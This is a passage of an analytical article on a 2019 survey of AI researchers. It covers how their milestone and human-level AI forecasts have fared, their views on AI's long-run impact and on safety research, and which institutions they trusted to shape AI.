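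The other explanation is that researchers had consistent views but disagreed about what work would remain after the milestones. Two people can both expect AI to write good Python by 2028, but disagree about whether HLMI will then be close or still need decades of work on robotics or reasoning. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* makes a similar point about benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems. A person may expect HLMI late because they expect slow progress on benchmarks, or because they think benchmark results are weak evidence of how close HLMI is.

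Epoch AI did find a link among the 421 people who took a survey about AI progress in 2025. Those who expected HLMI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. The respondents mostly followed AI forecasting on social media or through a newsletter, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. They may have thought more about how near-term progress leads to HLMI than a typical conference author in 2019.

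The 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys allow a cleaner comparison of group forecasts, because both used the "feasible" wording and the same method of combining answers. Grace and colleagues found that forecasts for 21 of 32 milestones moved earlier between the two surveys and 11 moved later; the average change was one year earlier. The 50% date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. Researchers' HLMI forecasts had changed much more than their milestone forecasts, almost the reverse of what the new authors' answers had suggested in 2019.

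Zhang and colleagues planned to score the milestone forecasts as they came due and check whether people's accuracy was related to their HLMI forecasts. Such scores may not help identify whose HLMI date to believe, because in the 2025 survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later.

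## How have the forecasts fared since?

The forecasts in the 2019 survey implied that AI would reach 1.65 of the milestones by January 2022, and it had reached one. It is too early to score the HLMI forecast. In later surveys, conference authors still expected HLMI around 2060 when asked in 2022, but by late 2023 they expected it in 2047.

### The score in January 2022

Zhang and colleagues checked both surveys' milestone forecasts against events up to 1 January 2022. For each milestone, they used the combined probability of success by that date to randomly draw a success or failure. They counted the successes and repeated the simulation 10,000 times to find the range of totals consistent with the forecasts.

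| Survey | Expected successes | 95% range | Actual successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.92 | 1 to 7 | 2 |
| 2019 | 1.65 | 0 to 4 | 1 |

Atari was the success from the 2019 list. In March 2020 DeepMind published Agent57, which beat the human benchmark on the 57 games researchers normally use. The milestone was worded "all Atari games", so counting it as met is slightly generous. Agent57 came about four years before the 50% date in the 2019 forecast. Most respondents had answered only five or six months earlier, and those who completed the corrected questionnaire in mid-March 2020 may have answered within weeks of the announcement.

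Poker was the other success from the 2016 list. Pluribus, a program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, beat top players at Texas hold 'em in July 2019, about two years before the date by which respondents to the 2016 survey had put the chance at 50%. The survey team therefore left poker out of the 2019 questionnaire.

StarCraft, another milestone that was only on the 2016 list, was a near miss. DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked in the top 0.15% of players on the game's European server but did not beat the very best. Angry Birds was a clearer miss, because AI had not beaten the best human players by early 2022. The winners of the Angry Birds AI contest had mostly been academic labs with modest computing resources, so a lack of effort may have been part of the reason. Zhang and colleagues thought that AI might already be good enough for the history essay and voice recording milestones,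 but they knew of nobody who had tested recent language models on them.

They concluded that neither total differed significantly from the forecasts. Their published p-values, 0.95 for 2016 and 0.84 for 2019, are the shares of simulated totals at least as high as the real one, so they test for too many successes, but the real totals were lower than expected. If gamma curves are fitted to the published dates, the chance of a total as low as the real one is about 17% for 2016 and 48% for 2019. Neither result is unusual, so both still support the conclusion.

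This conclusion does not hold when the forecasts are combined with the mean probabilities method, which suggests that researchers expected the milestones too early. The method makes the early parts of the curves much higher. Interpolating between the published dates gives roughly seven expected successes for 2016 and almost five for 2019. If the milestones were independent, as the team's simulation assumed, totals as low as the real ones would have had a chance of only about 1% for 2016 and 3% for 2019.

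The comparison is somewhat unfair to the 2016 respondents, because some milestones may have been feasible by 2022 without anyone attempting them. This caveat does not apply to the 2019 respondents, because they forecast public achievements.

### What the forecasts imply for December 2026

Zhang and colleagues' count stops in January 2022. Updating it would require, for each milestone, a dated result that satisfies every part of the milestone's wording. Milestones without such a result would be unscored rather than missed.

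The same gamma curves imply an expected total of about 11 successes among the 23 milestones by the end of 2026. The mean probabilities method gives about 12, so the choice of method matters much less than it did for the 2022 total. For January 2022, the gamma curves imply 1.69 successes, close to the published 1.65.

If the milestones were independent, a total between 7 and 15 would be consistent with the forecasts. The true range is wider because the milestones are related. One advance in language models could lead to success in translation, essay writing and programming at about the same time, so a high total might reflect a single unexpected advance.

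This table gives the approximate chance of success by the end of 2026 for 15 milestones, rounded to the nearest 5%, and the conditions each must meet to count as a success.

| Milestone | Chance by end of 2026 | What the wording requires |
|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds | 95% | Beat the best human players in the competition's human-against-machine challenge |
| Voice acting | 75% | An expert listener cannot tell the recording from a voice actor's |
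| Software vulnerability | 70% | A machine learning system finds a serious flaw in widely used software, mainly by reading the code |
| Translation | 65% | Match a fluent but untrained human, for most types of text and most popular languages |
| Laundry | 60% | Match the median clothing store employee in quality and speed |
| History essay | 50% | Ten pages, high grades in a college class, and no alarm from plagiarism detectors |
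| DEF CON hacking final | 45% | A fully autonomous system beats the best human team, which makes no substantial use of AI |
| Python code | 40% | Write concise, efficient, readable code for simple algorithms from a specification and examples |
| LEGO | 40% | Assemble any set from its pieces and instructions |
| IKEA chair | 35% | A fully autonomous robot is faster than the median human, using the standard manual |
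| Driving | 35% | Drive more safely and efficiently than the median human in a wide range of conditions |
| Putnam Competition | 30% | Perform as well as the best human entrants |
| Top 40 song | 25% | The system produces the complete audio, and the song reaches the US chart |
| Bestselling novel | 20% | The novel reaches the *New York Times* list |
| Publishable theorems | 10% | Routinely and autonomously produce and prove theorems fit for today's top journals |

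Of these milestones, Angry Birds is the most revealing if it remains unmet, because researchers were so confident about it. Publishable theorems would be the most revealing success, but that milestone requires a system to routinely come up with theorems and prove them without help. A system that proves one famous conjecture chosen by mathematicians, with a mathematician guiding the approach, has not met it, however important the proof.

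Several conditions have become harder to interpret since 2019. Plagiarism detectors then mostly looked for copied passages, but teachers now also use software that tries to recognise AI writing. An original AI essay could pass the first check and fail the second, and the wording does not specify which one counts.

Language models now write far harder programs than Quicksort, the sorting method used as the example in the Python milestone, so on an ordinary reading that milestone is met. But the questionnaire described a system given only a definition of a sorted list and several examples of lists being sorted, which suggests that the system should work out the method itself. A language model has seen Quicksort many times in its training data, so a strict scorer could ask for an equally simple algorithm that the model had never seen.

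The hacking milestone may become impossible to test. It compares an autonomous system with a human team that makes little use of AI, but the best teams have good reason to use AI once it helps them. If they do, the contest will stop providing this comparison around the time machines become good enough to win.

The song and novel milestones depend on the public as well as on the system. An AI-written novel could miss the bestseller list because of its marketing, or reach it without anyone disclosing that an AI wrote it. The wording also leaves unclear how much a human editor may contribute.

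A scorer therefore needs a rule for partial successes. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, describes one from the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich that grades its own predictions. A prediction with several conditions counts as right only if it meets all of them. Under that rule, the report graded two of its ten predictions from the previous year as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. Because half were partly right, a single success rate would have depended mostly on how the scorer counted them. The 2019 milestones would probably raise the same problem, since many combine a level of quality with speed, breadth or autonomy.

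### Software and robots

The January 2022 score can't show whether researchers were too cautious about software and too hopeful about robots. Both milestones met by then were games, and both were met early. But every 50% date in the 2019 forecast was still in the future, so any milestone already met had to be early.

Of the four robot milestones, the forecasts reached a 50% chance before the end of 2026 only for laundry. For LEGO, the IKEA chair and driving, they reached it in 2028. If the milestones are treated as independent, the forecasts gave about a 10% chance that AI would meet none of the four by the end of 2026. That outcome would be only weak evidence that the forecasts were too optimistic.

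The forecasts for software milestones have more room to err by being too late. If AI succeeded at the Putnam Competition by the end of 2026, it would be about four years ahead of the 50% date for that milestone. If it proved publishable theorems by then, it would be about 17 years ahead.

Other forecasts of recent software progress were mostly too slow. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with events over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 were also too slow.

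Epoch AI found less error in its survey of forecasts for 2025, where the median prediction on tests related to AI research was mostly accurate. Its respondents expected HLMI much earlier than respondents to the 2019 survey had. Both comparisons cover periods of a year or two, so they are only indirect evidence about forecasts made in 2019.

Researchers' later forecasts partly support the split between software and physical work. In the 2022 and 2023 surveys, Grace and colleagues found that the forecast dates for automating surgeons, truck drivers and retail salespeople were later than in 2016, while the date for AI researchers was earlier. Forecasts for narrower tasks fit the split less well. Of 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with 2016, 15 had later forecast dates, and most of those must be software tasks because few tasks in the surveys involve robots.

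This fits the low score for the 2016 milestones under the mean probabilities method, but later forecasts are an unreliable check on earlier ones. The 2023 survey included every task from 2016, whether or not AI had already done it. Respondents therefore gave future dates for poker and Atari, even though Pluribus and Agent57 had appeared years earlier. Some presumably did not know about those results, or thought the systems did not meet the tasks as worded. The questionnaire gave them no obvious way to say that a task was already done.

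### The HLMI date after 2019

AI Impacts repeated its 2016 survey in 2022 and 2023 with nearly identical questions. These are the combined forecasts as each team published them:

| Survey | Definition of HLMI | Method | 50% date | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | High-level | Mean probabilities | 2061 | 45 |
| 2019, new authors | Human-level | Median parameters | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022 | High-level | Mean probabilities | 2060 | 37 |
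| 2023 | High-level | Mean probabilities | 2047 | 24 |

AI Impacts first reported the 2022 survey's date as 2059, and many people still quote that figure. Grace and colleagues later explained that small changes to their code and better data cleaning had shifted it to 2060. The 2022 survey received responses from 738 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, a response rate of 17%.

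Between 2016 and 2022, the date barely moved, so the expected wait shrank roughly as fast as time passed. In 2023, after little more than a year, the date became 13 years earlier. The 2023 team also invited authors from four more publications and conferences, but their opinions were similar to those of the NeurIPS and ICML authors, so the wider sample probably doesn't explain the change. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the change in the 50% date had a p-value of 0.0001 among people given the fixed-probabilities framing. Even the framing that produced the later date in 2023 gave a wait of 34 years, which was shorter than the wait for the two framings combined in 2022.

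The 10% date moved much less, from 2029 to 2027, and most of the change was in the middle of the curve. The date for automating every occupation moved even further than the HLMI date, from 2164 to 2116, but it was still almost 70 years after the HLMI date.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys and are an obvious explanation for the change. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether researchers were responding to real progress or falling into an old habit of placing such systems 15 to 25 years away. The 2023 wait of 24 years falls in that range, but the waits in the three earlier surveys were between 37 and 45 years, so conference authors had not shown this habit before. They seem more likely to have been responding to new evidence, though the new date could still be wrong.

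The 2023 survey also estimated the timeline indirectly, by asking researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. At a constant rate of progress, the median time left to reach that level was 19 years. This is fairly close to the direct forecast of 24 years, but it depends on researchers' sense of how far there is to go, and progress in separate areas does not by itself produce a machine that can do everything.

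AI Impacts conducted another survey in 2024. In October 2025 AI Impacts described its results as "coming soon".

### Why nobody can score the 2060 forecast

The 2019 forecast gave human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) about a 2% chance of existing by the end of 2026. The forecast therefore predicted its absence, but so did almost any other forecast. A rival forecast that gave HLMI a 30% chance by that date would have given a 70% chance to what happened, compared with the 2019 forecast's 98%. The outcome would favour the 2019 forecast over that rival by a ratio of only 1.4 to 1, which a small amount of other evidence about AI progress could outweigh.

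An early arrival of HLMI would be more informative. The 2019 forecast gave it only a 5% chance by 2030, so HLMI by then would be strong evidence against the forecast. But events with a 5% chance sometimes happen, so one event can't show whether a forecaster's probabilities are generally sound. Scoring a forecaster properly takes many forecasts with known outcomes, which is why Zhang and colleagues planned to use the milestones.

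People may also disagree about whether HLMI has arrived. Checking the human-level definition thoroughly would require records of how well people did each listed task in 2019. The high-level definition is about feasibility, so it could be met without any public event to mark the date.

Lee raises a similar objection to the last prediction in the *State of AI Report*, which reads in full "AGI 2027". The prediction doesn't define AGI (artificial general intelligence), so at the end of 2027 its author and his critics could look at the same systems and disagree about whether it came true.

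### A panel that lasts

Zhang and colleagues hoped future surveys would follow more people for longer than three years, to show how individuals change their HLMI forecasts as AI progresses and whether forecasts change noticeably before a major advance. They also wanted to know which way of asking produces the most accurate answers.

The closest current project is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of experts and the general public. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the project will last three years and also includes superforecasters. The experts are computer scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists.

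Monthly surveys are a clear improvement on two surveys more than three years apart. If forecasts change, researchers can see whether they changed before or after a particular system was released. The 2019 panel's date for HLMI could have moved back and forth several times between 2016 and 2019 without the two surveys showing it. Because LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, it can also show which experts respond best to new evidence, if enough of its questions are settled before the project ends.

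LEAP is less useful for continuing the 2019 results. Three years is no longer than the gap Zhang and colleagues wanted to exceed, and the panel is not a sample of conference authors. Its definition of AGI also differs from both versions of HLMI. In LEAP's eighth survey (20 April to 11 May 2026), the median date for AGI was 2050, according to Lee. That is three years later than the HLMI date in the 2023 survey, even though LEAP's definition leaves out most physical work and should be easier to meet. The difference could come from who was asked, the question or the method, so it doesn't show that experts became more cautious after 2023.

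LEAP also asks about outcomes that are hard to judge. One question described several scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked panel members what share of the panel would later choose each one as the closest match. The question can have a definite answer because the institute can survey the panel in 2030. But a forecast of how people will vote is different from a probability that a scenario will happen. The institute's first report presented the answers as ordinary probabilities, and critics objected in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*. In November 2025 the institute corrected the wording to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the "rapid" scenario.

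AI Impacts' 2022 follow-up of the 2016 and 2019 respondents continues the 2019 panel more directly. Anyone who took part all three times would have made forecasts over six years using the same definition of HLMI. Those forecasts could show whether the 2019 panel's move to a later date lasted, but AI Impacts' summary of the 2022 survey includes no results from this group.

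## Did they expect HLMI to be good or bad, and did they want more safety research?

On average, respondents in 2019 expected HLMI to do humanity more good than harm. They still assigned some probability to disaster, and most wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

### Five possible outcomes

Zhang and colleagues asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and to judge its overall long-run impact on humanity by dividing 100% among five outcomes. They gave examples for two of the outcomes, "rapid growth in human flourishing" for extremely good and "human extinction" for extremely bad. The 2016 survey had asked a nearly identical question.

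| Long-run impact | Score in the analysis | Median probability, 2016 | Median probability, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 2 | 20% | 20% |
| On balance good | 1 | 25% | 27% |
| More or less neutral | 0 | 20% | 16% |
| On balance bad | −1 | 10% | 10% |
| Extremely bad | −2 | 5% | 2% |

The 2019 column combines answers from 373 people, including new authors and panel members. The two groups had different definitions of HLMI, but the team found no significant difference between their average scores.

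The 2% in the bottom row is the probability the typical respondent gave to an extremely bad outcome, not the share of researchers who expect extinction. The paper's appendix makes this unclear with the phrase "2% noting it could lead to human extinction". Extinction was only an example, so the 2% covers anything a respondent considered extremely bad.

### Why the medians don't add up to 100%

Each respondent's answers had to total 100%, but the 2019 medians total 75% and the 2016 medians 80%. Each median comes from whoever happens to be in the middle for that outcome, and it is usually a different person each time. Five invented respondents are enough to reproduce all the 2019 medians:

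| | Extremely good | Good | Neutral | Bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Ben | 45% | 38% | 5% | 10% | 2% |
| Chen | 20% | 50% | 24% | 5% | 1% |
| Dina | 5% | 10% | 35% | 25% | 25% |
| Emil | 10% | 27% | 16% | 40% | 7% |
| **Median** | **20%** | **27%** | **16%** | **10%** | **2%** |
| **Mean** | **30%** | **29%** | **18%** | **16%** | **7%** |

The means do add up to 100%. For the last three outcomes, they also match the means Zhang and colleagues published: 18% neutral, 16% bad and 7% extremely bad. Dina's 25% accounts for most of the gap between the median of 2% and the mean of 7%. If she had answered 60%, the mean would have doubled to 14% and the median would have stayed at 2%.

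Both figures are correct. The median is 2% because half of the respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of 2% or less. The mean also depends on how high the other half's estimates were, so quoting only the median leaves out a minority who thought such an outcome fairly likely.

### An average score of 0.59

The team also turned each person's answers into a single number, the expected value, by multiplying each probability by the outcome's score and adding the results:

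expected value = 2 × P(extremely good) + P(good) − P(bad) − 2 × P(extremely bad)

Ana's expected value is 1.60 and Dina's is −0.55. The published figure was 0.52 in 2016 and 0.59 in 2019, a little over halfway from neutral to "on balance good". The difference between the two years was not significant (p = 0.08) and would be small even if real, equivalent to moving seven percentage points of probability from "neutral" to "on balance good".

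The figure of 0.59 is labelled in a caption as the median of the respondents' expected values, but the main text doesn't specify which average it is, and it could well be the mean. The published means leave 59% for the two good outcomes together. For the mean score to be 0.59, the mean probability for "extremely good" would have to be about 30%, which is plausible given a median of 20%. The mean and median scores can differ considerably, as they do for the five invented respondents, whose mean is 0.59 and median is 0.83.

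A bigger problem is that the scale makes the step from "bad" to "extremely bad" the same size as the step from "neutral" to "good", so a 1% chance of human extinction cancels out a 2% chance of a mildly good outcome. Few people would accept that trade. If an extremely bad outcome counted as −10 instead of −2, the same forecasts would give an average score of about 0.03 instead of 0.59.

But rapid growth in human flourishing might also be worth far more than 2, so it is unfair to stretch only the bad end of the scale. If both extremes matter so much that the three middle outcomes hardly count, the mean probabilities of about 30% for an extremely good outcome and 7% for an extremely bad one would give a negative average only if the bad outcome was more than four times as bad as the good one was good. Some people think extinction is at least that bad and others don't. The survey asked respondents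 only for probabilities, and the analysts chose the values in the score. It is therefore safer to say that respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones than that they expected HLMI to be worth the risk.

Zhang and colleagues found that 11% of respondents gave the two good outcomes a combined probability of 100%, leaving none for neutral or bad ones, and suggested that this could be overconfidence. That seems right if these respondents meant their answers literally, since it is hard to see how anyone could rule out a bad result from a technology that doesn't exist yet. But a hurried respondent may have treated the question as multiple choice and typed 100 beside the outcome that seemed most likely.

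### Less fear of disaster than in other surveys

The 2019 survey's median probability of extremely bad outcomes is unusually low. AI Impacts reports that the median probability of human extinction or something similar has been at least 5% in all of its own surveys, across several versions of the question.

The order of the questions may be one reason. In 2016, Grace and colleagues placed the impact question after questions about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI that does its own research rapidly becomes far more capable than people. Thinking about this scenario could make extreme outcomes seem more likely, though only some respondents would have seen these questions first, because each received a random selection. No questions of this kind appear in the papers on the 2019 survey.

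The easier definition of HLMI may also have contributed, because machines that do 90% of today's tasks sound less dangerous than machines that do everything. The panel, which kept the old definition, gave similar average scores, but it was small, and groups with similar averages can still differ on one outcome.

The drop in the median may also exaggerate the change in opinion. People tend to give round numbers, so many answers will be 0%, 1%, 5% or 10%. When the middle of the group lies between two popular answers, a small change in who responds can move the median from 5% to 2%. The p-value of 0.08 is for the overall score, not for this drop.

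### Two definitions of safety research

In the 2019 survey, 68% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, up from 47% in 2016, but the team had changed the definition of AI safety research after consulting researchers who worked on it. In 2016, 35% wanted more priority and 12% wanted much more, while 41% were content with the current level and 11% wanted less. The text of the 2016 paper gives the total who wanted more as 48%, probably because of rounding.

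| | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Research aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI, beyond what better capabilities would achieve anyway | Research that makes AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend |
| Examples | Interpretability for the sake of safety; long-term existential risks; formal verification of AI; policy research on public benefits | Interpretability; robustness to unfamiliar or deliberately misleading inputs; matching the operator's true intentions |
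| Who should prioritise it | Society | The tech industry, academia and governments, for instance |

The 2016 definition distinguished safety research from ordinary progress in AI, but the 2019 one includes a good deal of that progress, because a system that handles unfamiliar inputs and does what its operator wants is also a better product. Many machine learning researchers already worked on robustness or interpretability, so some respondents were in effect judging whether their own field deserved more support. The new definition also dropped existential risk, the most contentious of the 2016 examples.

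In a 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues showed respondents an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a very capable system could do great harm if its goals didn't quite match human values. About 70% thought this problem was at least moderately important, but 63% considered it less valuable to work on at the time than other problems in AI. Researchers who took long-term risk seriously could still see work on it as a poor use of effort, so a definition of safety research that brought this risk to mind may have lost their support.

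The new definition could therefore explain the whole increase of 21 percentage points. About half of the people who had been content with the current level would have had to switch to wanting more, which is plausible given how much the definition changed. Zhang and colleagues described the result as significant growth in support but added that the definitions might explain it.

Later evidence suggests that opinion did change at some point. In the 2023 survey, which reused nearly all the 2016 questions, Grace and colleagues found broad agreement that research on minimising AI's risks should have a higher priority. Fewer than half of the 2016 respondents had wanted more of this research. But ChatGPT was released between the 2019 and 2023 surveys, so the change may have come after 2019.

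Both surveys asked how much safety research should be prioritized relative to its priority at the time, which further complicates the comparison. If safety research grew between 2016 and 2019, a researcher who gave the same answer in both years wanted more of it in 2019 than in 2016.

### How much they knew about it

The 2019 team also asked respondents how familiar they were with AI safety research, on a scale from 0 to 4. The average was moderate. Only 3% said they were not familiar at all, while 15% said they were very familiar, for which the questionnaire gave the example of having worked on the topic. These ratings also depend on the definition of safety research, since someone who had spent years on misleading inputs to image classifiers could fairly claim to be very familiar with it without having read anything about catastrophic risk.

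*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts had little exposure to the central concepts of AI safety, and that those who knew least about them were the least concerned about catastrophe. This may be because learning about the arguments makes people more worried, but people who are already worried also have more reason to learn about them.

AI Impacts found no such pattern in a related comparison from 2023. Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median chance of 5% that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. The median for all respondents was the same. Both results may be right, because thinking about social impacts differs from knowing technical concepts. But AI Impacts' result makes it unlikely that an excess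 of worried people among respondents produced its 5% median.

### What researchers have said since

The 2023 survey gives the clearest evidence that researchers can be both hopeful and worried about HLMI. Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists (about a third of all respondents) still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Of the pessimists, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. Depending on the wording of the question, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

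More recent figures come from LEAP, a panel whose experts are not all AI researchers. In its eighth survey, the Forecasting Research Institute found that 57.5% of the experts expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42.0% of the public. But 68.4% of the experts thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

The panel's next survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), asked about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. The rapid scenario, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work, is closer to HLMI. That estimate is five times the 2019 median for extremely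 bad outcomes, but some of the gap is to be expected, because a catastrophe can kill a tenth of humanity without coming near extinction.

Researchers may also differ over what the best outcome would be. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that forecasters expected large gains in health and wealth from AI but almost no change in life satisfaction by 2040, however fast AI advances. A respondent in 2019 with the same expectations could have called the result extremely good or only "on balance good", depending on how they understood "human flourishing".

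Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That goes well beyond wanting more safety research, which a person can support while hoping that AI advances as fast as possible. The 2019 papers report no question about slowing down, so we can't tell how many of the 68% would have favoured it.

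## Whom did researchers trust to shape AI?

On average, respondents trusted scientific associations and international research bodies the most, and trusted the Chinese government very little. Most Western technology companies came in between, with Facebook far behind the others.

The question asked respondents to suppose that an organisation could strongly shape the development and use of advanced AI, and then to rate how much they trusted it to do so "in the best interests of the public". A rating of 0 meant no trust at all, 1 not too much, 2 a fair amount and 3 a great deal. Each person rated five bodies, which the software drew at random from a list of about 20, so most bodies received roughly 100 to 130 ratings. Zhang and colleagues published these averages in the governance paper:

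| Body | Mean trust (0 to 3) |
|---|---|
| Non-governmental scientific associations | 2.12 |
| Intergovernmental research organisations, such as CERN | 2.08 |
| European Union | 1.98 |
| Partnership on AI | 1.89 |
| United Nations | 1.74 |
| OpenAI | 1.50 |
| Microsoft | 1.43 |
| DeepMind | 1.37 |
| Google | 1.35 |
| US government | 0.94 |
| Military of the country where the respondent does research | 0.83 |
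| Facebook | 0.58 |
| Baidu | 0.50 |
| Chinese government | 0.38 |

CERN is the European particle physics laboratory, which many governments fund together. The Partnership on AI, a consortium of technology companies, academics and civil society groups, scored well above the companies in the table.

Trust in international and scientific organisations was moderate by the labels on the scale, although the paper's abstract describes it as high. Only the top two bodies averaged more than "a fair amount". OpenAI, the most trusted company, averaged 1.50, halfway between "not too much" and "a fair amount". That could mean that most respondents were lukewarm about OpenAI, or that some trusted it a great deal and others hardly at all.

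### How precise the ranking is

The order of the four most trusted companies means little. Zhang and colleagues tested the 0.24 gap between the EU and the UN and got a p-value of 0.010, which implies a standard error of about 0.09. If other comparisons were about as precise, a gap between two bodies had to be at least roughly 0.18 to be significant at the 5% level. OpenAI was only 0.15 ahead of Google, while Google led Facebook by 0.77, more than four times the threshold.

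The EU's lead over the UN may have depended partly on how respondents interpreted "EU". The team meant it to include the EU's government, relevant institutions within its borders, such as universities, or both. Some respondents may have thought only of the authorities in Brussels, while others may have included their own employers.

### Chinese and Western companies

After consulting experts on the Chinese AI industry, the team included three Chinese companies in the survey list: Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba. All three scored significantly lower on trust than every American company on the list except Facebook.

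On average, respondents whose first degree was American rated Western companies 0.71 points higher than Chinese ones, while those whose first degree was Chinese rated Western companies 0.27 points higher. The difference between the two gaps was significant (p < 0.001).

Respondents with Chinese degrees still preferred Western companies to Chinese ones, and they trusted Western companies more than respondents with American degrees did, so national loyalty can't fully explain the pattern. It may partly reflect a general tendency to rate institutions higher. But the gap between Western and Chinese companies was also smaller among these respondents, which a uniform tendency would not produce.

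Both groups were small. Only 84 respondents had first degrees from China, so they would have given about 60 ratings to the three Chinese companies combined. Most of them no longer lived in China, and people who moved abroad may trust Western companies more than colleagues who stayed do. The results are therefore weak evidence of what researchers in China think.

Respondents with American degrees also trusted the Chinese government and military significantly less than those with Chinese degrees. Some people with family or career ties to China may have hesitated to give its government a low rating, even though the team promised to keep individual answers private. The survey can't distinguish this caution from real trust.

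### Researchers and the American public

Researchers trusted the UN much more than the US military, while the American public trusted the military more. The figures for the public come from Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, which used a similar four-point scale.

| | US public, 2018 | Researchers, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| US military | 1.56 | 0.73 (only those working in the US) |
| United Nations | 1.06 | 1.74 |

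Machine learning researchers and the public both trusted Facebook less than any other American technology company. The public also had a high opinion of academics. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, reports that the public trusted university researchers and the military most to develop AI, and trusted US government institutions less than technology companies.

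The public had answered different questions about a year earlier. People rated their confidence in some bodies to develop AI and in others to manage its development and use. Where they had answered both questions about a body, the team averaged the results. Zhang and colleagues told the researchers to assume that each body already had the power to shape AI, leaving them to judge only whether it would use that power well. They explain that they wanted to measure trust in an organisation's benevolence and integrity, not its capability.

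This difference could have widened both gaps. If a researcher and a member of the public both thought the UN means well but achieves little, the researcher could reasonably rate it high and the member of the public low. For the US military, the researcher's rating would be the lower one, since people who doubt its aims may still consider it competent.

Wording probably doesn't explain everything, though. Zhang and colleagues cite a separate survey in which 83% of American adults had at least a fair amount of confidence in the military to act in the public's best interests. That question was about the military's intentions and didn't involve AI. The public's trust in the military therefore seems to go beyond respect for its competence, and researchers working in the United States apparently did not share that trust.

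The US military's score of 0.73 is based on fewer people's ratings than most of the other scores, because the team asked only some of the respondents working in the United States or China about the military, and excluded the few answers from China. Even if only 25 people had rated it, sampling error would be unlikely to explain a gap of 0.83 points.

It is less clear how much of the gap comes from being an AI researcher. The respondents were overwhelmingly male and highly educated, and many of those working in the United States had grown up elsewhere. A foreign doctoral student has less reason than most Americans to regard the US military as their own. To isolate the effect of working in AI, the team would have needed to compare researchers with other people of the same nationality and education. The dispute over Project Maven had also given AI researchers a particular reason to think about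 the military's use of their work.

### What the scores measure

A high trust score doesn't mean that researchers wanted that body to govern AI. Someone could trust a scientific association to act in the public interest and still think it shouldn't write laws. Respondents also didn't have to choose between bodies or consider what each would give up by acting in the public interest. A company may lose money by doing so, while a scientific association often has much less at stake.

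Researchers may have given neutral, scientific organisations the highest trust scores because these bodies didn't sell products or fight wars. Zhang and colleagues point out that these organisations also played a relatively small role in developing and managing AI. Researchers may therefore also have trusted them because they had never held enough power over AI to make unpopular decisions. If so, an organisation's score would probably fall once it gained real influence.

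The score of 2.08 for research organisations like CERN is especially hypothetical, because no such organisation existed for AI. Governments have less reason to compete over discoveries in particle physics than over advanced AI, so respondents who admired CERN had to guess whether a similar body for AI would stay as open and cooperative when its results had large commercial and military value. The score is better evidence that researchers liked the model than that they would have trusted any particular institution built on it.

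The questionnaire's example of a scientific association was the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society for people in the respondents' own field, so respondents were close to rating themselves. It would be surprising if they distrusted such a body, and people outside the field might rate it differently.

The team replaced "don't know" and missing answers with an overall mean, which adds some uncertainty to the scores. Some respondents had presumably never heard of the Partnership on AI or had no opinion of Baidu. If the team used each body's own mean, the scores stayed the same. But the paper's description could also refer to the mean for all the bodies, which would have pulled every score towards that mean.

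Suppose that one in five people shown Baidu gave no rating, and that the team assigned each of them 1.3, roughly the average of the 14 scores in the table. Then:

0.50 = 0.8 × (mean of actual ratings) + 0.2 × 1.3

Baidu's average among the people who rated it would be 0.30. By the same calculation, the average for scientific associations would rise from 2.12 to about 2.3. The gap between the top and bottom of the table would therefore be wider than published, and the broad ranking would hold. Smaller differences could change, because respondents probably skipped obscure bodies more often than famous ones. The team did not release individual answers, so outsiders can't recalculate the scores.

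### How the bodies have changed

OpenAI's score is the most out of date. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and the 2018 survey of the public used it as an example of a nonprofit. In March 2019 it announced a move to a "capped-profit" structure, a hybrid of a nonprofit and a company that limited investors' returns. Researchers rated it six months later, when some may still have thought of it as a nonprofit and others as a company.

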